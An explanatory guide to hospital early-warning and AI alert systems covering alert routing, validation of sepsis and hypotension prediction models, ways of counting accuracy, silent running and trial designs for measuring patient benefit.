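Fall alerts from cameras and similar room sensors leave staff little time to respond, an estimated 30 to 60 seconds at Emory Healthcare. Suppose the alert takes 5 seconds to arrive, a nurse needs 10 seconds to leave another task and the walk takes 25 seconds. The nurse arrives after 40 seconds, which is soon enough if the patient falls after 60 seconds but too late if the fall comes after 30.

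There is no time here to alert people one after another. Even a 15-second check of the picture by a remote observer would raise the total to 55 seconds. The system should alert the observer and all the nearby nurses at once, and cancel the alert for the others as soon as one of them accepts. If the room has a speaker, the observer can ask the patient to wait for the nurse, though a confused patient may not understand.

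With four nurses nearby, 20 alerts a day sent by this route would cause 80 interruptions, so a hospital should limit such alerts to patients who are likely to fall. It should also move the patients at highest risk to rooms close to the nurses' station, because halving a 25-second walk saves more time than most software improvements could.

### Acknowledging an alert and accepting responsibility

The calculations above count an alert as answered when someone accepts it, but many systems record only that someone pressed a button. A nurse may press it to stop the noise, to show that the message arrived or to promise to see the patient, and the system records all three the same way.

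Escalating an alert to a second person does not guarantee that anyone will acknowledge it. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* (Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2022), 50 surgical patients at a British hospital wore a sensor that sent alerts to their nurse's phone. The nurse got a reminder after 15 minutes, and the senior nurse on the ward got an alert after 30. Of the 51 alerts, staff acknowledged 27, after an average of 154 minutes, and never acknowledged 23 (45%). The remaining alert had no recorded time.

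When nurses acknowledged an alert, they chose a reason or an action from a list. In eight cases the patient was eating, talking or sleeping, and in three the patient was off the ward. Nurses took a full set of vital signs in six cases, replaced the electrodes in two and did nothing in four. A hospital that counted all 27 acknowledgments as responses would greatly overstate how often the alerts led to an examination.

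A better system offers three buttons. "Seen" stops the sound but lets the chain continue. "I'm going" stops the chain and makes that person responsible until they record an assessment or hand the patient to someone who accepts. If neither happens within the time limit, the chain starts again. "I can't go" moves the alert to the next person without the two-minute wait.

The system also needs to confirm that each alert was delivered. Otherwise, an alert that never reached a phone looks the same as one that a nurse ignored. A hospital can use a system without confirmation for convenience, but it needs another way to raise the alert, such as a sound at the bedside or a screen that somebody is assigned to watch. A system that confirms delivery can react as soon as confirmation fails, without waiting out the time allowed for the nurse to respond.

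Confirmation that an alert was delivered does not show whether the nurse looked at the phone. The record needs a separate time for each stage, from sending and delivery to acceptance and examination of the patient.

### What a written rule must contain

Staff should be able to find out who has to act, and by when, without asking anyone. A rule for the 30-bed example ward might read as follows:

| The rule must state | Example |
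|---|---|
| Recipient | The patient's nurse, according to the current shift's assignments |
| Time limits | Accept within 5 minutes and see the patient within 30 |
| Backup | The nurse in charge after 5 minutes, and the rapid response nurse after 10 |
| Night cover | From 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the rapid response nurse is the first backup |
| Network failure | If a phone doesn't confirm delivery within 1 minute, the system rings the ward's landline, which uses a separate line |
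| Model failure | After 30 minutes without new scores, the IT desk calls the nurse in charge, and nurses calculate a simple score by hand at each round |

The system should address each alert to a role and match that role to a name when it sends the alert, because a fixed list of names becomes wrong at the next shift change. It should also match the role to someone else during breaks, since a nurse who leaves the ward for half an hour may keep the phone on.

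The escalation rule should cover nights separately because the daytime backup may not be available then. Kaiser keeps both its remote nurses and its rapid response nurses on duty at all hours. A hospital that can't afford this should state in the rule who covers the hours when those nurses are off duty. The rule should also name a backup for the rapid response team, for times when the team is already treating someone.

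Staff can easily overlook a failure of the model, because they also receive no alerts when the system is working and no patient triggers one. At the higher threshold in the example, the ward averages 4.3 alerts a day. If they arrive independently, about a quarter of eight-hour shifts will have none, so nobody would find a quiet shift suspicious. The software should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, and a separate system should warn staff when that signal stops. Slides from Kaiser Permanente list periodic brownouts, buggy code and an overloaded platform among the problems with an early version of its system.

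### Finding failures in the log

Most failures of a route leave a recognizable pattern in the times that the system records:

| What went wrong | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The alert went to a nurse who had gone home | A recipient whose shift ended before the alert |
| The phone was off or out of range | A sending time but no delivery time |
| Two recipients left the patient to each other | Both opened the alert and neither accepted |
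| Someone accepted but didn't go | An acceptance followed by no new vital signs, note or order |
| A reviewer dismissed a real danger | A dismissal followed within hours by a rapid response call or a transfer to intensive care |
| The backup was the same person | Two steps in a row to one phone or pager |
| The model had stopped receiving data | Scores based on old readings while new ones are in the record |

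These patterns are only a reason to look closer. If a nurse goes to the patient at once but writes the note two hours later, the log looks the same as if nobody had seen the patient. AHRQ reports that rapid response nurses at Kaiser met the program's requirements more than 90% of the time. Kaiser measured this by checking for a standard phrase in the record within three hours of the alert. The phrase is good evidence that somebody dealt with the alert, but it doesn't show when the nurse reached the bedside. Escobar could not determine exactly when clinicians acted after an alert, which is one reason the study couldn't explain how the program might have saved lives.

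A hospital can fill this gap by having nurses tap a badge or the patient's wristband when they enter the room. If that isn't possible, someone can ask the staff about a small sample of alerts on the same day, while they still remember what happened. The sample should include dismissed alerts as well as unanswered ones, since a dismissed alert looks resolved and nobody else is likely to check it.

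## Testing a system before staff see its alerts

A hospital can find many of a system's faults before any nurse receives an alert. There are four tests, which become slower and more expensive as they get closer to real use:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Past records, usually the developer's | Whether the model separates sick patients from well ones | Whether it works in another hospital |
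| Local validation on the hospital's own past records | Which threshold suits each unit, and roughly how many alerts it brings | Whether live data arrive late or incomplete |
| Silent running | Latency and the real number of alerts | How staff respond |
| Simulation with staff | Whether staff notice an important alert among other work | How staff behave after months of false alerts |

None of these tests can show whether patients do better, which requires a study of the system in use.

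### The Epic Sepsis Model on past records

Epic, which makes the deterioration index described earlier, also sells a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, and it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

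Researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction model, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, so it can't show whether an alert came in time.

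The 2021 study also found that the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. The model would have triggered alerts in 38 hospital stays for every one patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked more closely at this problem in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers measured the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the late scores:

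| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. One likely reason is label leakage, meaning the model's inputs contain hints of the outcome it is meant to predict. The first version uses antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders them raises the patient's score. The doctor may then receive an alert about a patient they are already treating.

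Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because earlier predictions also have less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, about 60% as much as the AUC of Epic's model. An Epic spokesperson responded that other organizations had published good results with the model in clinical use, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

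Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when scores produced after clinicians had acted were excluded. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' own suspicions.

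### How treatment distorts the results

To test a model, researchers label each patient as having had or not had the event it is meant to predict. Treatment can make these labels misleading, so a model can look less accurate on a ward that treats its patients well. Suppose a model correctly detects that a patient is getting worse, but a nurse has noticed the same signs and calls a doctor, who treats the patient in time. The patient never has an emergency, so the alert counts as false.

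Treatment can also affect which patients are labeled as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, a patient has sepsis if an organ is failing and doctors suspect an infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treats doesn't count as a case. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these for a patient with a failing organ, the orders can cause the alert to be counted as a correct prediction.

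Wong and colleagues warn that the alerts could have inflated their results by influencing the orders of staff who saw them during the study. The rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version replaced the old one, which suggests that the effect was small. Silent running removes this problem because staff don't see the alerts, but clinicians still prevent some of the events that the model predicts.

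### Why AUC says little about alert burden

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, for five and a half months. They had trained it on the group's own earlier patients. They then compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits, using thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity:

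| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Under the SEP-1 definition, the model has its highest AUC, yet about 93% of the visits it flagged were false positives. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients and does not account for how rare the event is.

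Easy cases can also raise the AUC. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. At the best-balanced threshold for this group, the system flagged 36% of the patients and still missed 31% of the sepsis cases.

The lead times probably differ largely because the definitions place the start of sepsis at different times. The median time from arrival to the start of sepsis was 1.7 hours under Adult Sepsis Event, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours under SEP-1, and the lead times follow the same order. A vendor could therefore advertise an earlier warning just by choosing a definition under which sepsis starts later. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024)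 found that even small changes within Sepsis-3 can affect predictive performance.

### Four ways to count the same alerts

Results also depend on what researchers count. Suppose a model scores six patients every hour from midnight to 11 p.m. on one day, and its alerts are silenced for eight hours after each one. An emergency here means a call to the rapid response team.

| Patient | Scores above the threshold | Alerts sent | Emergencies |
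|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00, 11:00 | 10:00 | 12:00 |
| B | 5:00, 11:00, 12:00 | 5:00 | 14:00 |
| C | 5:00, 6:00, 7:00, 8:00 | 5:00 | 9:00, 21:00 |
| D | Every hour | 0:00, 8:00, 16:00 | None |
| E | 15:00 | 15:00 | None |
| F | None | None | None |

A score or an alert counts as true if an emergency follows within six hours.

- **Per score:** Of the 34 high scores, 8 are true, so the positive predictive value is 24%. The model produced 24 scores in the six hours before emergencies, and 8 of them were high, so the sensitivity is 33%.
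- **Per alert:** Staff receive seven alerts, of which two are true (A's and C's). The positive predictive value is 29%.
- **Per event:** Two of the four emergencies had an alert in the six hours before them, so the sensitivity is 50%.
- **Per patient:** The model flagged five patients at some point, and three of them had an emergency. The positive predictive value is 60%. All three patients with an emergency had an alert, so the sensitivity is 100%.

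A vendor who counts per patient could truthfully report 100% sensitivity for a system that missed half of the emergencies. B's alert counts as a success, although it came nine hours early and the snooze then hid two correct warnings. D's three false alerts count as one mistake.

With real data, too, a model's measured accuracy depends on how its predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently in three hospitals near Boston, without training it on local patients. When they evaluated it per hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they checked each hour's score against the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was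 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues explain why the count per stay overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it includes only the eight hours before onset, which leaves out earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alert about them. Adding an eight-hour snooze to the hourly analysis lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones, as with patient B.

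The share of alerts counted as correct also depends heavily on the time allowed between an alert and the event. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the model's first version in two emergency departments in Houston. Among visits with an alert, 7.6% counted as correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% if it could occur at any time during the visit, even before the alert.

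Nurses can use the positive predictive value per alert, measured after the snooze, to judge how far to trust an alert. Hospitals can use sensitivity per event to estimate what share of emergencies the system will miss. Counting per patient suits decisions that staff make once per stay, such as adding someone to a watch list. Counting per score is useful mainly to developers comparing models.

### Measuring useful lead time

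Even a correct alert is useful only if it comes before clinicians have acted and leaves them enough time to respond. To measure this, a hospital needs to know when the alert for each event came, when clinicians first acted, and the latest time an alert would have been useful. The first sign of action might be an order for a test or drug, or a call to a doctor.

Suppose that, on the ward with the six patients, an alert must come at least two hours before an emergency to be useful. A's alert at 10:00 just meets this limit, but it would not have helped because a nurse had already called the doctor at 9:40. C's alert came at 5:00, four hours before the emergency, and nobody acted until 8:00. If a nurse takes 30 minutes to reach the patient, the alert would have let staff act two and a half hours sooner. Only one alert in seven would have been useful, and it would have helped with one emergency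 in four.

In the Houston emergency departments, the median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had started. The second version does better. Wong and colleagues found that its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

At Emory Healthcare, which had the shortest median lead time, a quarter of these alerts came 36 minutes or less before clinicians acted. If clinicians had taken 30 minutes to respond to those alerts, they would have acted at most six minutes sooner.

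Very long lead times can also be misleading. At Oregon Health & Science University, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis. Wong and colleagues measured from the first high score of the stay, and a high score three days before sepsis may well have had another cause. A hospital should set a maximum lead time, such as 12 hours. It should also report what share of all events had a useful alert, because a median lead time leaves out every event that the model missed.

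### The dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index

How researchers select data can make a model look much better than it is. The best-known dispute over this is about the Hypotension Prediction Index, software that warns anesthesiologists of low blood pressure during surgery. It analyzes the pressure wave in an artery and predicts whether the average pressure will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

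The original study reported a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87% 15 minutes before low blood pressure occurred, according to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* (2022). At one threshold on the study's published curve, the specificity was 100%, so every patient who reached that threshold would later have low blood pressure. An editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* (2022), called this unlikely because events such as sudden blood loss are hard to foresee.

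Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that the problem came from how the developers chose their data. The developers used pressures below 65 as examples of low blood pressure and pressures above 75 as examples of normal pressure, and left out the range between. But they also used readings from the minutes before each episode of low pressure, which could fall within that range.

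Suppose 100 patients have a pressure of 70, and 20 of them drop below 65 in the next 15 minutes. The data would include the readings from those 20 as warnings of low pressure but leave out the 80 patients who stayed at 70 or recovered. A pressure of 70 would then appear to predict low pressure every time, although only one in five patients with that reading develops it.

A model trained on such data learns to predict mainly from the current pressure. In a study of 100 surgical patients, the index had a correlation of 0.99 with the pressure at the same moment, according to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025).

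In reply, Davies, Sessler and Jian (2024) tested the index with both backward and forward analyses in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. A backward analysis, like the one in the original study, starts from known episodes and looks at what came before them. A forward analysis starts from each reading and checks what happens next, which is closer to how a clinician uses the index. *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, presents a similar comparison with data from nine earlier studies. Four of its ten authors worked for Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the index.

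A forward analysis is the right way to measure accuracy, but it can't correct for the selection in the training data. It also doesn't show whether the index adds information beyond the pressure already on the screen. *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective* (2024) reports that, in a study that followed patients during surgery, a simple pressure threshold predicted low pressure about as well as the index. An alarm set a little above 65 might therefore work as well. Any vendor of a predictive model should have to show that it outperforms a simple alternative like this.

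### Comparing alert rules during surgery

A good forecast can also lead to poor alerts. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, trained a model on surgical recordings from one hospital to predict how far and how long blood pressure would fall below 65 mmHg in the next 15 minutes. Its error was 24% lower than that of a simple forecast based on the latest pressure.

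The model updated its forecasts every five minutes, and Zhao then tested three rules for turning them into alerts. For each rule, Zhao chose the threshold that caught the most episodes in a separate group of patients with no more than one false alert every four hours.

| Rule | Episodes caught | Alerts that warned of a new episode | Alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at one high score | 10.9% | 8.2% | 0.51 |
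| Alert after two high scores in a row | 16.3% | 14.0% | 0.45 |
| Alert at one high score and stay on until it falls below half the threshold | 13.1% | 11.0% | 0.46 |

The rule that waited for a second high score caught more episodes with fewer alerts than the rule that needed only one. This is possible because a rule that ignores brief spikes can use a lower threshold for the same number of false alerts. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the final test the two-score rule produced 0.23 false alerts an hour and the one-score rule produced 0.15.

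The best rule caught only 96 of 589 episodes, with a median warning of six minutes. About half of its alerts were false, and roughly another third either came during an episode or repeated an earlier warning. Some of the alerts counted as false may have been correct, because the anesthesiologists in the recorded cases may have given treatment that prevented the episode.

Zhao also allowed each alert to count for only one episode. An alert that stayed on had to switch off and on again before it could count for another. Without such a limit, an alarm that never stopped would be counted as detecting every episode.

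### Local validation

A hospital should repeat these tests on its own past records before it installs a system, because results vary widely between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version of Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

The second version's results also varied between health systems, even after each had trained it on local patients. To reach 60% sensitivity, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged visits at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory.

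Local validation should also count the patients whom the model can't assess. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases means the model caught about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70).

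### Silent running

Testing a model on past records can make its alerts seem earlier than they would be in use, because the records may show when a nurse took a reading but not when the nurse entered it. Silent running uses the data as they arrive, so it includes this delay.

**Length.** A silent run should last long enough to include a reasonable number of events. The number needed to estimate sensitivity is about:

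events needed = 3.84 × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin of error²

To measure a sensitivity of 80% with a margin of 10 percentage points, the hospital needs 61 events. The example ward has 0.6 deteriorations a day, so it would need about 100 days. A margin of 5 points would take more than a year on one ward, but about six weeks on ten similar wards. Tuttle and colleagues' data cover 11 weeks. The run should also include nights, weekends and, if possible, a busy season. The hospital should keep the model unchanged throughout, as Dutta and colleagues did, and restart the count if the model changes.

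**Timing of each step.** The system should record how long each part of the delay lasts, up to the moment it would have sent an alert. The hospital can measure delivery time by sending test alerts to a few phones. It also has to time any step that depends on a person. In Houston, the sepsis alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so a score could cross the threshold long before anyone saw a warning.

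**Alerts per shift.** At its higher threshold, the example ward would average 1.4 alerts per shift, but if they arrive independently, about one shift a week will still have four or more. Alerts also tend to cluster soon after patients arrive. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a visit were high enough for an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A unit that admits many patients will therefore get more alerts than the hospital's average suggests.

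Two clinicians should independently review a random sample of alerts, along with events the model missed. They should first see only what was in the record at the time of the alert, because knowing the outcome would bias them. For each alert, they can judge whether the patient was getting worse, whether staff already knew and whether they would have done anything differently. If 10 of 100 sampled alerts are useful, the share among all alerts is probably between about 4% and 16%. The review can also identify correct alerts that were counted as false because staff treated the patient in time.

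Reviewers who look at patients still in the hospital need a rule for contacting the ward when they find someone in danger. The hospital should mark those patients in the results, because the review may have changed their care.

Silent running is harder when a hospital already uses an older system. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions of Epic's model silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in this position can still run the new model silently alongside the old one, but the old model's alerts will influence treatment and therefore the labels.

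### Simulation with staff

A hospital can use simulated patients to test safely whether busy nurses will notice an important alert, which silent running can't show. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, set up a simulated 20-bed unit with realistic tasks and alarms. Sixteen nurses took part in groups of four, and each nurse looked after five patients. Every nurse worked both with and without a wearable device that made it easier to see what each alarm was about.

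The median response time to important alarms was 8.12 minutes without the device and 3.27 minutes with it. Among the quarter of nurses who improved most, the average fell from 17.76 minutes to 1.33. The device didn't remove any alarms, so it seems to have helped nurses decide which ones to answer. This fits the earlier evidence that nurses respond selectively and need information to do it well.

Sixteen nurses is a small sample, and the lead author worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors. Nurses in a simulation also know that something will probably go wrong, so they may be more alert than on a normal shift. The experiment is better evidence that the display matters than it is of how fast nurses would respond on a real ward.

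A hospital can use the same method for an AI system by hiding a few of its alerts among the ward's usual alarms and tasks. It should measure how long nurses take to reach the patient, including the slowest responses, and ask them what they thought each alert meant. The simulation should include false alerts in the proportion found during silent running, because nurses who see only correct alerts will learn to trust the system too much.

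### What to ask a vendor for

A vendor should be able to provide at least these figures, all at the threshold and snooze setting that it recommends:

| Figure | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Event definition | The exact criteria, when the clock starts and how common the event was |
| Sensitivity per event | Every event, including those in patients whom the model couldn't score |
| Positive predictive value per alert | The time allowed between the alert and the event |
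| Alert burden | Alerts per patient-day and in the busiest shifts, by type of unit |
| Useful lead time | The share of all events with an alert that came before clinicians acted and early enough for a response |
| Latency | The median and the slowest 5%, from measurement to delivery |
| Comparison | The same figures for a simple score or threshold on the same patients |
| Source of the data | The hospitals, dates and number of events, and whether staff could see the alerts |

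## Finding out whether alerts help patients

An accurate alert helps a patient only if staff act on it and acting sooner changes the outcome. To find out whether alerts help, researchers have to compare patients whose staff see the alerts with similar patients whose staff don't. Few have done this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine learning alerts in emergency departments, and only three of them measured patient outcomes in real use.

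Study designs differ mainly in how they find the similar patients:

| Design | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized patients | Chance decides whose alerts staff can see | The same staff treat both groups |
| Alternating weeks | Alerts are on one week and off the next | Habits carry over from week to week |
| Wards in random order | Wards start at different times until all have alerts | Other changes over time can look like an effect of the alerts |
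| Interrupted time series | Results after the launch against a continuation of the earlier trend | The trend may have changed for another reason |
| Before and after | Patients after the launch against patients before it | Every other change counts as an effect of the alerts |

### Randomizing patients

When patients are randomly assigned to get alerts or not, any other differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, including differences nobody recorded. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial of Epic's sepsis model in its emergency department from August to December 2019. Staff could see the model's warnings for 285 patients, and the hospital silenced them for another 313. Patients in the first group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the second, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study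 Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Over 28 days, the first group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for the second.

According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system placed a warning flag in the patient's record and automatically notified a pharmacist. The trial can't show how much the flag and the pharmacist each contributed to the improvement.

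The same model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan. The two results are compatible, because a model that catches only some cases can still speed up treatment for those. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the Cleveland trial, told Contagion that the Michigan study measured how well the model performs, while his trial tested whether physicians do better with it.

The same doctors and nurses treated both groups, which makes the effect of the alerts harder to measure. A doctor who sees several sepsis alerts in the morning may look harder for sepsis in the afternoon, including in patients whose alerts are hidden. If alerts save an hour and this extra vigilance saves half an hour for the comparison group, the trial would show a gain of only 30 minutes. The trial would instead overstate the benefit if alerts draw staff away from the comparison group, as may have happened in the intensive care trial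 described earlier.

### Alternating weeks

A hospital can reduce the blurring by turning alerts on for everyone one week and off the next. Leisman and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, did this for a year at one large hospital. They wanted more patients to receive the three-hour sepsis bundle, a set of steps that includes blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids.

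Clinicians saw a first alert in every week of the trial, and a patient entered the study when a clinician answered that sepsis was likely. If any step was still missing an hour before its deadline, the system paged the responsible clinician, but only in alternate weeks. The trial therefore tested reminders about patients whom staff had already recognized as likely to have sepsis.

Among the 1,377 patients who were due a reminder, 22.7% received the whole bundle on time in the weeks with pages, compared with 17.1% in the weeks without. Deaths within 28 days were almost the same, at 8.4% and 8.3%. With groups this size, the margin of error on that difference is about three percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit or a harm.

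Clinicians can also predict which weeks will have pages if the weeks alternate. A clinician who knows that pages are on might be slower to say that sepsis is likely, and the two groups would then contain different kinds of patients.

### Switching on wards in random order

Randomizing whole wards keeps most staff in one group at a time. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without alerts, and a few wards get them at each step, in random order, until all have them. Researchers can compare wards with and without alerts in the same month, and can also compare each ward before and after its alerts began.

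The SCREEN trial used this design in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the alert, which used a simple rule and no AI. A patient got one point each for systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, at least 22 breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert.

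The nurse then had to tell the medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The physician had to assess the patient and record whether the illness looked like sepsis. The system then stayed silent for 24 hours if the answer was "yes" and for 12 hours if it was "no". The nurse in charge of the ward also got a notification on a mobile device, and managers received a report every two weeks on how many alerts staff had answered. The system calculated the same alerts on wards still waiting for it, but hid them.

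Critical Care Reviews reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in the hospital within 90 days on wards with alerts, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards without them. Yet after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (margin of error 7% to 23%). The two results can both be right. Suppose deaths are rising for an unrelated reason, and alerts cut them by 15% wherever they are on:

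| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 3.0%, off | 3.0%, on | 3.4%, on |
| Ward B | 3.0%, off | 3.5%, off | 3.4%, on |

The average is higher with alerts on (3.3%) than with them off (3.2%) because most of the periods with alerts came later, when patients were sicker. Only the second period allows a fair comparison, and ward A does better in that period.

Something similar happened in SCREEN. Covid-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients on wards with alerts and 5.2% on wards without them, and patients with weakened immune systems were also more common on the wards with alerts. The raw comparison was therefore biased against the alerts. But the estimated benefit depends entirely on a statistical model to separate the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. If Covid-19 affected the wards with alerts differently from the wards still waiting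 for them, the model could correct too much or too little.

The size of the benefit is also hard to explain. The trial estimated one fewer death for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 fewer deaths on the wards with alerts. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was hidden, a difference of about 330 patients. By a similar calculation, about 370 more patients received new antibiotics at some point during their ward stay. Preventing one death for every two or three additional patients treated would be remarkable, so the true effect is probably smaller, unless the alerts also improved care in ways these figures don't capture.

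The measured effect was probably too small because nurses acknowledged 12% of alerts in the comparison group, compared with 73% in the screening group. This probably happened because some patients moved to wards where staff could see the alerts.

The alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher with alerts, and the odds of newly developing *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause, were 30% higher. Emergency calls for suspected cardiac arrest also rose, though *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes that this may not reflect more actual arrests. However, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure.

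### Comparing results with the earlier trend

Many hospitals switch on alerts everywhere at once, which leaves no wards without alerts for comparison. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, in which they measure the trend in patient outcomes before the launch, project it forward, and look for a sudden departure from that projection.

In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis screening in about 608,000 patients at three English trusts, which run public hospitals. The screening tools checked patients' vital signs against fixed rules, and one trust used a paper version. Staff responses ranged from looking at the record to visiting the patient.

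Deaths were lower after the launch at all three trusts, but only one showed a clear effect, with the odds of death 14% lower (margin of error 5% to 21%). That trust's alert also used blood test results. At another trust, deaths had already been falling before the launch, and there was no clear further drop. At the remaining trust, the difference disappeared after adjustment for the type of patient and the time of admission.

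Deaths at this third trust had been rising before the launch. Hospitals often act when their figures are bad, and bad figures tend to improve without help. Honeyford and colleagues checked for a general improvement by also examining patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, whom a sepsis alert should not affect, and found no matching drop in deaths. This makes it more likely that the alert reduced deaths, but can't rule out another change in the care of infections.

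At the two trusts without a clear overall effect, deaths seemed to fall among older patients. Because one trust in the study screened patients on paper, some of the benefit may come from regular screening, whether or not a computer does it.

### Comparing patients before and after

The simplest design compares patients before and after the launch, but new staff, a new policy or a mild flu season can look like an effect of the alerts. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) give this as their reason for choosing a stepped-wedge design in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*.

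Sepsis alerts can also distort mortality figures by changing who counts as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital recognizes 100 cases a month, and 20 of those patients die. An alert then identifies 50 more patients with milder sepsis, one of whom dies. Sepsis mortality falls from 20% to 14% (21 ÷ 150), although the alert has saved nobody. Arabi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some earlier studies found large drops in deaths after only small improvements in treatment. Honeyford's group avoided much of the problem by including everyone with a serious bacterial infection, whether or not they had a recorded diagnosis of sepsis.

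COMPOSER is a deep learning model that two emergency departments in San Diego introduced in December 2022. It makes no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, which reduces false alerts. Nurses saw the alert and decided whether to tell a physician. In more than half of cases, they said they would do so immediately.

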